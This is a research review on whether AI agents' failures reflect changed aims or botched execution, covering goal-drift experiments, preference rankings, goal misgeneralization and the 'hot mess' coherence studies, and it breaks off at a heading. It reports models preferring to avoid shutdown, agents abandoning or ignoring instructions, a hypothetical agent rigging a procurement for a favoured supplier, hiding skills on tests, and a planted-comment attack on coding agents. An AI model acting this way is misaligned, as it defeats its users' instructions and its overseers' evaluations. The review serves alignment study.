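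Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. That question has a correct answer, so the discrepancy is confusion about a fact. The moral dilemmas have no such answer, so different values are a more natural explanation there, but Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. One model, Gemma 4 31B, needed only a single ranking for the moral dilemmas.

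Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for multiple rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using examples of seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. They varied the severity of the examples and the order of the options, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted one ranking. Random answers to the 21 pairs of principles would do so only about once in 416 attempts. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. A mixture of rankings could account for just 13 sets.

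Chawla and colleagues asked which description predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether a description fits all of a model's probabilities. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong. But if the mixture is even roughly right, a model could pursue different aims in two runs of the same prompt without making a mistake in either. Variation between runs would then not always indicate poor execution.

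Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can create a ranking that doesn't exist. When they averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Yet for three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Swapping the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the violation that a model had called the worst of seven became the second least serious. This is a problem for Mazeika and colleagues, who routinely average over the two orders. Averaging removes a bias towards the first option, but it may also hide that the preference depends on how someone asks. However, the five models in the newer study answered without reasoning, and might have been steadier if they had reasoned first.

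### Preferences that differ by context

Here, a preference is context-dependent if the model ranks the same options differently depending on its task. Running one prompt repeatedly can't reveal this variation.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, directly tested whether models' goals change with the context. They gave five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral prompt with no task beyond the question. The model had to reason about the options as part of the writing task and then choose one. Together, the models made more than 1.2 million choices. Part of the study compared 15 countries, asking for example which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The rest used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, including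 lives saved, money gained or owed, and an AI avoiding shutdown.

The researchers checked whether a change of context matters more than any other change to a prompt. They repeated the country comparisons on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with reworded prompts and at different temperatures, then counted how many statistical tests showed a significant change in the model's choices.

| What changed | Tests with a significant change |
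|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of tests would show a change by luck alone, so temperature had no visible effect, but context clearly did. The changes also had a pattern, with all five models ranking countries in the Global South relatively high when they wrote a video script and relatively low under the neutral prompt. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the neutral prompt, which earlier studies treated as showing the model's real preferences, is just another context and often an unusual one.

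The researchers calculated an exchange rate for each pair of the 50 outcomes, meaning how much utility one outcome has relative to the other. They did this in all five contexts and divided each pair's largest rate by its smallest. The median ratio was 2.47, so a model that valued one outcome twice as much as another in one context might value it about five times as much in a different context. The median ratio was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.69, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

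These factors somewhat overstate the real change. Every estimate is noisy, so the largest of five will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Ratios also become erratic when the second outcome has a utility near zero. That probably explains some of the cases in which rates changed more than twentyfold, but it should affect the median much less.

The broad order of the outcomes was stable across contexts. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For example, a model that preferred curing Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war did so both in a school essay and on Reddit. Most changes were between outcomes closer in value. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and rankings of human lives, animals and the AI's own survival were among the least stable. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet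 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

These findings bear on standing goals because nobody told the models what to value, but the task may have given them a reason to choose differently. A speechwriter who works for two rival politicians writes different things for each while keeping the same opinions. Similarly, a model asked to write a Reddit post might choose what a typical Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. Either way, a test in one context is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour in another. But the difference matters to anyone worried about a lasting hidden aim, because a model that changed only its guess may still have stable preferences,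 which could show when the task doesn't call for someone else's.

The most capable model in the study was also the most sensitive to context, and the least capable was the least sensitive, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Even so, the result shows that a model can have few contradictions within one context and large differences between contexts. Agent B is an example, because someone who tested it only on specifications would find a perfectly steady preference for the supplier.

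### Choices and actions

Most of the evidence so far comes from forced choices, in which the model has to pick one of two options and nothing happens afterwards. A model that says it would rather prevent its own shutdown than save some money has not tried to prevent a shutdown. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the preferences models state often differ from what they do, as psychologists have long found with people.

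Mazeika and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing how models act. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked the answers against the utilities they had estimated from forced choices. The utilities partly predicted the answers: the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but named something else in up to 40% of cases.

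In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Models generally chose the short version of a job over the long one more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In an office, an agent with this second preference might leave awkward jobs undone if it could pick its own work. But the models made single choices followed by short tasks, so the results don't show whether a model would keep to a preference through dozens of steps or overcome an obstacle to satisfy it.

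### Goal drift

Studies of goal drift give an agent a goal in its instructions and measure how far its actions move away from that goal over many steps. The results therefore concern task goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) say in *Technical Report* that they did not test goals that a model acquires in training.

Goal drift is different from the loss of accuracy that often comes with long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Even capable models sometimes fell into a loop of useless behaviour and rarely recovered. An agent in such a loop may still be trying to make a profit, while an agent whose goals have drifted could run the business smoothly for some other purpose.

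Arike and colleagues made their agents portfolio managers at an imaginary investment firm. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. It also received messages that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. For example, if its goal was to cut emissions, someone might email to complain about poor returns for pensioners. The researchers scored drift by comparing the agent's purchases with those in a run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

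All four models drifted in at least some conditions. The scores, which have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with plain instructions to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 with instructions to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the researchers added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal.

In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profits for a while, as a means to cutting emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy ones they shouldn't have.

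Further experiments suggested that the agents were partly copying their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's history with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, drift was low, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense but kept the rest of the history, drift increased with the number of nonsense examples. Most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, so they treat this evidence as only suggestive.

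Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a score that depends on what the agent owns at each step, so that an agent can recover if it corrects itself. If *S* is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal, *M* is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and *B* is the total budget, drift at step *t* is

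*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S*ₜ − *M*ₜ) ÷ *B*ₜ

An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0. One with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1.

Under the same kind of pressure, every newer model showed no drift or almost none over all 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers kept for comparison, drifted. This suggests that developers had largely solved the original problem within about a year.

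The drift came back when the newer models each took over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. They continued it for 10 more steps, with the original instructions still in place. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept going in the wrong direction and mostly made the drift worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift.

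Inherited drift varied between tasks. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Its instructions were to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered in this simulation after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B had serious trouble in both versions of the test. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The trading result also relies on a single bad run by GPT-4o mini, so the exact amounts of drift may not carry over to other cases. But such handovers are realistic, since a company might well give a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one, along with the full record of the first model's work.

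Another experiment shows that users sometimes want an agent's goal to change. Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profits for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on maximising profits, which was perfectly consistent with their earlier behaviour but a complete failure to follow the new instructions. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to cutting emissions.

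Some of what these studies count as drift may not involve a change of aim. Under the formula, an agent that leaves its whole budget uninvested scores 0.5, the same as one that splits the money evenly between the two goals, even if it was only slow to act. The models that took over after a long temporary goal had stated the right goal, but they often put new money into the right stocks without selling the old ones. This is the nearest these experiments come to Davidson's person in bed, who decides one thing and does another, but it could equally be poor bookkeeping. GPT-5 mini drifted partly because it misunderstood its budget, and it stopped once the instructions said clearly that the budget included stocks it already held.

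In other cases an agent may abandon its task goal because that goal conflicts with a stable one it already has. Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when a message appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into their models. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested this more directly with three models and three pairs of conflicting values. The coding agents readily dropped instructions that went against security or privacy, but they resisted pressure to give up either value. Violations tended to increase over a run, and comments in the code were enough to encourage them.

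The study includes only a limited analysis of causes. If its explanation is right, the agent's goals would seem unstable to someone who looked only at the broken instructions, even though someone who knew how strongly it favoured security could have predicted which instructions it would break. An attacker with the same knowledge could make the agent ignore a legitimate order by planting a comment about an invented security flaw.

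## How to tell a changed aim from a botched action

A procurement agent might slant a specification towards one supplier, and that supplier might still come second. The agent may have added up the scores wrongly, like agent A, or its aim may have changed so that it scored the bids on their merits, like agent B. An auditor who has only the final ranking can't tell which happened. Watching the agent for longer helps less than one might expect.

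### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the agent wants it. A planner *p* turns the reward function into a policy *π*, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. All of the agent's skill is in the planner, and so are all of its errors and biases. The observer knows the policy and tries to work out which planner and reward function produced it, so that

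*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer in the proof has a huge advantage over any real auditor, because it knows the policy perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Even so, it can't rule out a single reward function. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs *π* anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme pairs that fit any behaviour at all:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
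|---|---|
| Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | It follows *π* whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what *π* does: reward 1 for that, 0 for anything else | It always takes the action with the highest reward |
| Not to do what *π* does: reward −1 for that, 0 for anything else | It always takes the action with the lowest reward |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these three, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any pair that generates the policy needs only a little more code to produce the policy itself, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. The three extreme pairs add only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are among the simplest explanations. Counting the program's running time as well as its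 length doesn't remove the problem.

They also argue, less formally, that any pair people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to record which of the agent's habits are errors and how large each one is. This step is open to doubt. A reasonable pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate very complicated behaviour. But another part of the result doesn't need it. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

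(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

An agent that wants the supplier to win and plans well behaves exactly like an agent that wants the supplier to lose and gets everything backwards. The two explanations are also about equally simple, since a program for the second agent needs only two extra minus signs, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planning, so simplicity can't distinguish an aim from its opposite.

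People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions they didn't get from observation. A common normative assumption in machine learning is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often than worse ones and errs at random. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. If an agent always converts yen wrongly and so overpays Japanese suppliers, an observer who assumes random errors will conclude that the agent wants to pay them more.

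Another way to add information is to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting as if his were stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. If Alice were a program, an inspector could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if the variable labelled as an estimate of the cards really is one, and a language model's internals aren't labelled.

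Telling a changed aim from a botched action in an AI agent depends mostly on two modest assumptions. The first is that an agent is more likely to do things that serve its aim than things that defeat it. The second is that an agent that shows a skill in one situation can usually use it in a similar one. Behaviour alone doesn't establish either assumption, but few people would reject them.

### What repeated runs can reveal

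Repeated runs can at least show where an agent's behaviour varies. Let *Y* be 1 if the agent chooses a harmful option and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C* be the context. The law of total variance splits the variation in *Y* into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *C*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *C*])

The term E[Var(*Y* | *C*)] is the within-context variation, averaged over all contexts. The term Var(E[*Y* | *C*]) is the between-context variation, which is how much the agent's average behaviour differs across contexts.

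Two hypothetical agents each choose the harmful option half the time. The random agent has a 50% chance of choosing it in every context, while the switching agent always chooses it in half of the contexts and never in the rest. If an agent chooses the harmful option with probability *q* in some context, the variance within that context is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for the random agent and zero for the switching agent. The switching agent's probability in each context is either 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from its overall average of 0.5, so its between-context variance is 0.5², or 0.25.

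| | Random agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices overall | 50% | 50% |
| Within-context variation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Between-context variation | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a tester runs one prompt 100 times, the random agent will choose the harmful option about 50 times. The switching agent will choose it either 100 times or not at all, so it will look consistent, and on half of all prompts it will also look safe. Running 20 different prompts once each doesn't distinguish the agents either, because both will make about ten harmful choices. The tester needs several prompts and at least two runs of each. If the tester runs ten prompts twice each, the switching agent will always make the same choice both times, but the random agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so on all ten.

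Small numbers of runs also make the two terms harder to separate. With ten runs per context, the random agent's observed rates would still scatter around 50% with a variance of 0.25 ÷ 10, or 0.025. This could be mistaken for a small effect of context, so a careful tester subtracts it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, in comparisons between two models, randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of test questions does.

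In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied the same law to benchmark scores. They changed the wording of standard test questions without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos or extra spaces or by paraphrasing. They then separated the variance between questions, which arises because a model reliably finds some harder than others, from the variance within each question as its wording changed. The variance within questions made up as much as half of a model's total variance. They ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness, so they treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

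Their results also show why between-context variation isn't always a change of aim. A typo gives a model no reason to want a wrong answer, but it can make the question harder. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning. Similarly, an agent that always botched long tenders and never botched short ones would vary a lot between contexts and not at all within them, even though its aim stayed the same. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the writing task, models' comparisons of countries shifted significantly in 40% of tests on matters of taste, but also in 31% of tests on matters of fact, such as life expectancy.

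If Chawla and colleagues are right that models switch between several rankings, within-context variation isn't always error either. Looking at the steps within each run can help distinguish switching from error. Suppose each of the four steps in a contract favours the supplier half the time. If each step is decided independently, all four will point the same way in one run out of eight. If the agent draws one aim at the start and keeps it, they will point the same way in every run. Such agreement isn't conclusive, because one early mistake can also push all the later steps in the same direction.

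### Checking whether the agent could have done better

An agent that falls short of a goal may lack the necessary skill, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases by first measuring the skill on its own. In one task, a model had to choose two virtual blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. It didn't know the blocks' heights, but it could measure any block as often as it liked. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so the average of several was more accurate than one.

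The researchers separately asked each model just to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it believed to be tallest. This showed how well the model would do if it measured as carefully during the whole task as it did when measuring was its only job. If *R* is the height of the tower, goal-directedness is

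*GD* = (E[*R* actual] − E[*R* random]) ÷ (E[*R* full use of skill] − E[*R* random])

For example, if random stacking gives towers averaging 15 cm, full use of the model's skill would give 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, the score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupted it. A final task combined all of this with blocks of unknown height. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

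Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o could build almost any tower it was told to, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design.

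Long contexts often make models less accurate, so the researchers tested whether this explained the shortfall by leading the Gemini models through the same subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

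The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks took place in the same toy world, and the models are now old. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions.

A low score makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that the aim has changed. The model might not see how the parts of the task fit together, though in the logs the models almost always had the right approach. It might also have a standing goal that competes with the task. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that hurries for this reason is weighing two aims in a way the user dislikes, rather than being careless.

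The company could test its procurement agents in a similar way. If A gets totals wrong just as often when its only job is to add them up, its mistakes in the scheme reflect limited skill. If B can explain, when asked, how to weight the criteria so that the supplier wins, inability doesn't explain its fair scoring. However, an agent with a reason to hide a skill could deliberately do badly on the subtask, which would make its work on the whole task look like its best effort.

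### Moving the coin

Everitt and colleagues' method measures effort towards a goal that the researchers have chosen. To find out which goal an agent is pursuing, researchers need a situation where different goals lead to different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues created one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with the moved coin described earlier. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it, still dodging the enemies and jumping over the obstacles.

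The agent stayed skilled, which is evidence that the problem lay in its aim. If its abilities had broken down, it would probably have died or got stuck, and the researchers counted such runs separately. But its aim hadn't changed when the coin moved. The aim had presumably been to go right all along, though no one could have told this from the old levels. The agent is misaligned but, as far as the experiment shows, coherent.

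Success rates alone would have been misleading, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level and an agent can pick it up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that an agent trained in this way still got the moved coin about 59% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, so the trained agent's success rate is little evidence that it wanted the coin. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

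"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "go right". Yet the critic, the part of the system that learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Someone who looked inside the agent and took the critic's estimates as its aim would have expected it to stop there. This real system presents the same difficulty as Alice's program, because the part that seems to represent the agent's aim is a poor guide to what the agent does.

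The fix also supports the view that the agent had learned the wrong aim. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find them anywhere in the level. The agents could already run and jump, so the new levels mainly taught them to go for the coin.

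Langosco and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a calculation for a small grid world. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square, averaged over all possible goal squares, and compared this with the path's probability if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. An agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a single route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and a starting probability for each, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Langosco and colleagues accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

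A company could test for a changed aim by swapping the suppliers' names on two bids of different quality. If A scores the bids, the higher marks should tend to go to whichever one carries the favoured name, with arithmetic errors in both directions. If B scores them, the higher marks should go to the better bid.

### Restating the goal

An agent may also go wrong because it has stopped acting on an instruction from early in a long job. A researcher can test for this by returning to the moment just before a bad decision, inserting a reminder of the goal and letting the agent continue. If it now acts correctly, it had the skill and will follow the goal when reminded. If it makes the same choice again, forgetting probably wasn't the cause.

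*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes "state drift", in which an agent acts on an outdated fact or constraint although the current one is in its context. For example, a purchasing agent might order for the old delivery date after reading that the date had moved. The researchers counted a failure as drift only after excluding other causes, such as missing information or a badly formatted answer. Reasoning didn't help DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 84% on 50 questions without it and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping an explicit record of the current state improved results. An agent can therefore act on outdated instructions without preferring them to the current ones, and more reasoning may not correct the error.

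The result of reminding an agent of its goal is hard to interpret, because the reminder also changes the context. If an agent has drifted from cutting emissions to making profits and a reminder brings it back, it may have forgotten the goal, or it may have dropped the goal and picked it up again. The researcher could insert an unrelated message of the same length to check whether any interruption has the same effect. The researcher could also remind the agent of the competing goal. If the agent follows whichever goal it read last, it isn't steadily pursuing either one.

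The test also works better for task goals than for standing goals, because a researcher can repeat an instruction word for word but has to guess how to word an aim that nobody gave the agent.

### Agents that name the right goal and don't act on it

In the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models that named the right goal still held on to the wrong stocks. The researchers describe such models as "aware of the correct goal, but seemingly incapable of pursuing it effectively". They count this as goal drift because the instructions explicitly required the models to use the whole budget, and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings.

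The argument from other settings is an informal version of Everitt and colleagues' method of using performance on one task to predict a skill in another. But selling may be harder after dozens of steps with no selling on record, so the context might have changed the difficulty rather than the aim. The clearer instructions that stopped GPT-5 mini's drift resembled a restatement of the goal, although they came at the start rather than right before a decision. They made little difference to most of the other models. Menon and colleagues suggest that vaguer instructions may leave an agent truly uncertain, or may let it choose a reading that suits its existing preferences. Most models also varied considerably between runs, which would fit either random mistakes or a different aim in each run.

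The case is borderline because stating a goal is also behaviour. A model produces the sentence "my goal is to maximise profit" in the same way as it produces an order to sell shares, but the two may depend on different parts of the context. The sentence could come from its instructions and the order from the pattern of earlier trades. Keeping the old stocks is a botched action if the sentence is the better guide to the model's aim, but if the trades are the better guide, the sentence is only an accurate report of what someone asked for. More transcripts of the same kind won't settle this without an assumption about which behaviour counts for more.

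New experiments could help distinguish a changed aim from a botched action. Researchers could give the model the same portfolio without the trading history. If it promptly sold the stocks that didn't fit its goal, it would clearly have the skill, and the history would be the likely obstacle. They could then put the history back and restate the goal just before a trade. If the model still kept the stocks, it might aim to keep them or only be repeating a pattern. Under Carlsmith's practical standard, it has the aim if assuming so helps predict its behavior elsewhere. For instance, researchers could tell it that the firm will sell the old stocks automatically unless someone objects. A model that aimed to keep them would have a reason to object, while one that had merely failed to sell them would probably let the sale go ahead.

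## What the "hot mess" studies measure

Moving the coin tests one agent at a time. Two related studies examine whether AI systems in general behave more or less consistently as they become more capable. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, opened the discussion in 2023 with the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* and co-wrote a paper with measurements in 2026. Both works are about "coherence", but neither measures goal coherence directly.

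### The 2023 survey

Many accounts of AI catastrophe describe a system that relentlessly pursues one wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein points out that such a system would have to be both more intelligent and much more coherent than any human or human institution. People are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they have conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they usually do something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt or on chance, and they rarely seem to be following another clear goal. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

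To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them together listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five participants then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters didn't know the hypothesis, and each received the list in a random order.

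The more intelligent one group of raters considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. This held separately for living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. At the same level of intelligence, raters judged the models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein describes the survey as a pilot because it asked a few people with similar backgrounds.

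The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because of how the coherence questions were worded. Three questions guided their ratings: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as an attempt to optimise "a single fixed utility function", how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree it is not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

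Things with simple goals, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at one temperature, do very well on the first two questions. The third question is whether an entity's actions defeat one another. A commenter under RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. A buyer with several priorities has a more complicated goal than a thermostat, but needn't undermine any part of it. Raters who focused on different questions could therefore rank the same buyer very differently.

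The third question may also measure poor execution. Sohl-Dickstein told the intelligence raters to judge capability and ignore how effectively an entity uses it. The coherence raters got no such instruction, and an agent that makes revealing mistakes looks self-undermining. Agent A always wants its favourite supplier to win, but a rater who saw it leave a note in the auditors' folder might well call it a hot mess.

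Another possible distortion Sohl-Dickstein mentions is that people may not understand what intelligent entities are trying to do. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because more of its behaviour puzzles us. The essay also accepts that an entity could become more effective while becoming less coherent, since its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. For example, an entity that has a capability of 100 and applies 40% of it coherently still applies more than four times as much as one that has a capability of 10 and applies 90%.

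### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They did the research in 2025 through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave a model the same task many times, compared its results with a known target, and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

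Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with behaviour that serves no stable goal. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions *q*, it is

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance(*q*) ÷ Σ Error(*q*)

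A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all its errors come from inconsistency.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers multiple-choice science questions | Correct answer |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice general-knowledge questions | Correct answer |
| SWE-bench | Fixes 500 reported problems in real software | Code that passes all the tests |
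| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about, for example, its own survival | Answer labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Searches for the lowest point of a function | The lowest point |

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. These were current in mid-2025 and are now well behind the best models. For the existing benchmarks, the researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they usually ran each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there partly reflects the change of examples as well as chance. Average scores became stable at around 30 samples, although scores for single questions might still change with more samples.

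For the multiple-choice questions, they asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for a probability for each option, which let the models express uncertainty. Suppose *p* is the set of probabilities in one run, and *p̄* is their average across runs, calculated as a geometric mean and rescaled to add up to 1. The error then splits as follows:

E[−log *p*(correct)] = −log *p̄*(correct) + E[KL(*p̄* ‖ *p*)]

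The first term on the right plays the role of squared bias, and the second is the variance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A version based on squared errors gave similar results.

### A tiny error with a high score

The arithmetic is simpler for SWE-bench. Each problem comes with unit tests, which are small programs that check the model's code. Each run either passes or fails a given test. If *y* is the share of runs that pass the test, the squared bias is (1 − *y*)² and the variance is *y*(1 − *y*). These add up to an error of 1 − *y*, so the error-incoherence for a single test is *y*, the pass rate.

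| Runs that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

If many tests count equally, the formula gives the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another attempt. This shows how much a user could gain by trying again.

But it also means that a model that almost never fails can have nearly the highest possible score. RobertM uses nearly the same figures as the last row and asks why such a score should reassure anyone about the model's goals. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The ratio also leaves out how much harm each failure does, and one failure in a thousand might be a misspelt comment or a deleted database.

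In a revised blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues explain that they chose a ratio to separate the type of error from the error rate. That is reasonable, but anyone worried about damage also needs to know the rate. Suppose we measured agent A's errors against its own aim of helping its supplier. If A completed 99.9% of its steps correctly, its few remaining errors could be almost entirely variance, and A would be far more dangerous than when it failed often.

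### Longer reasoning

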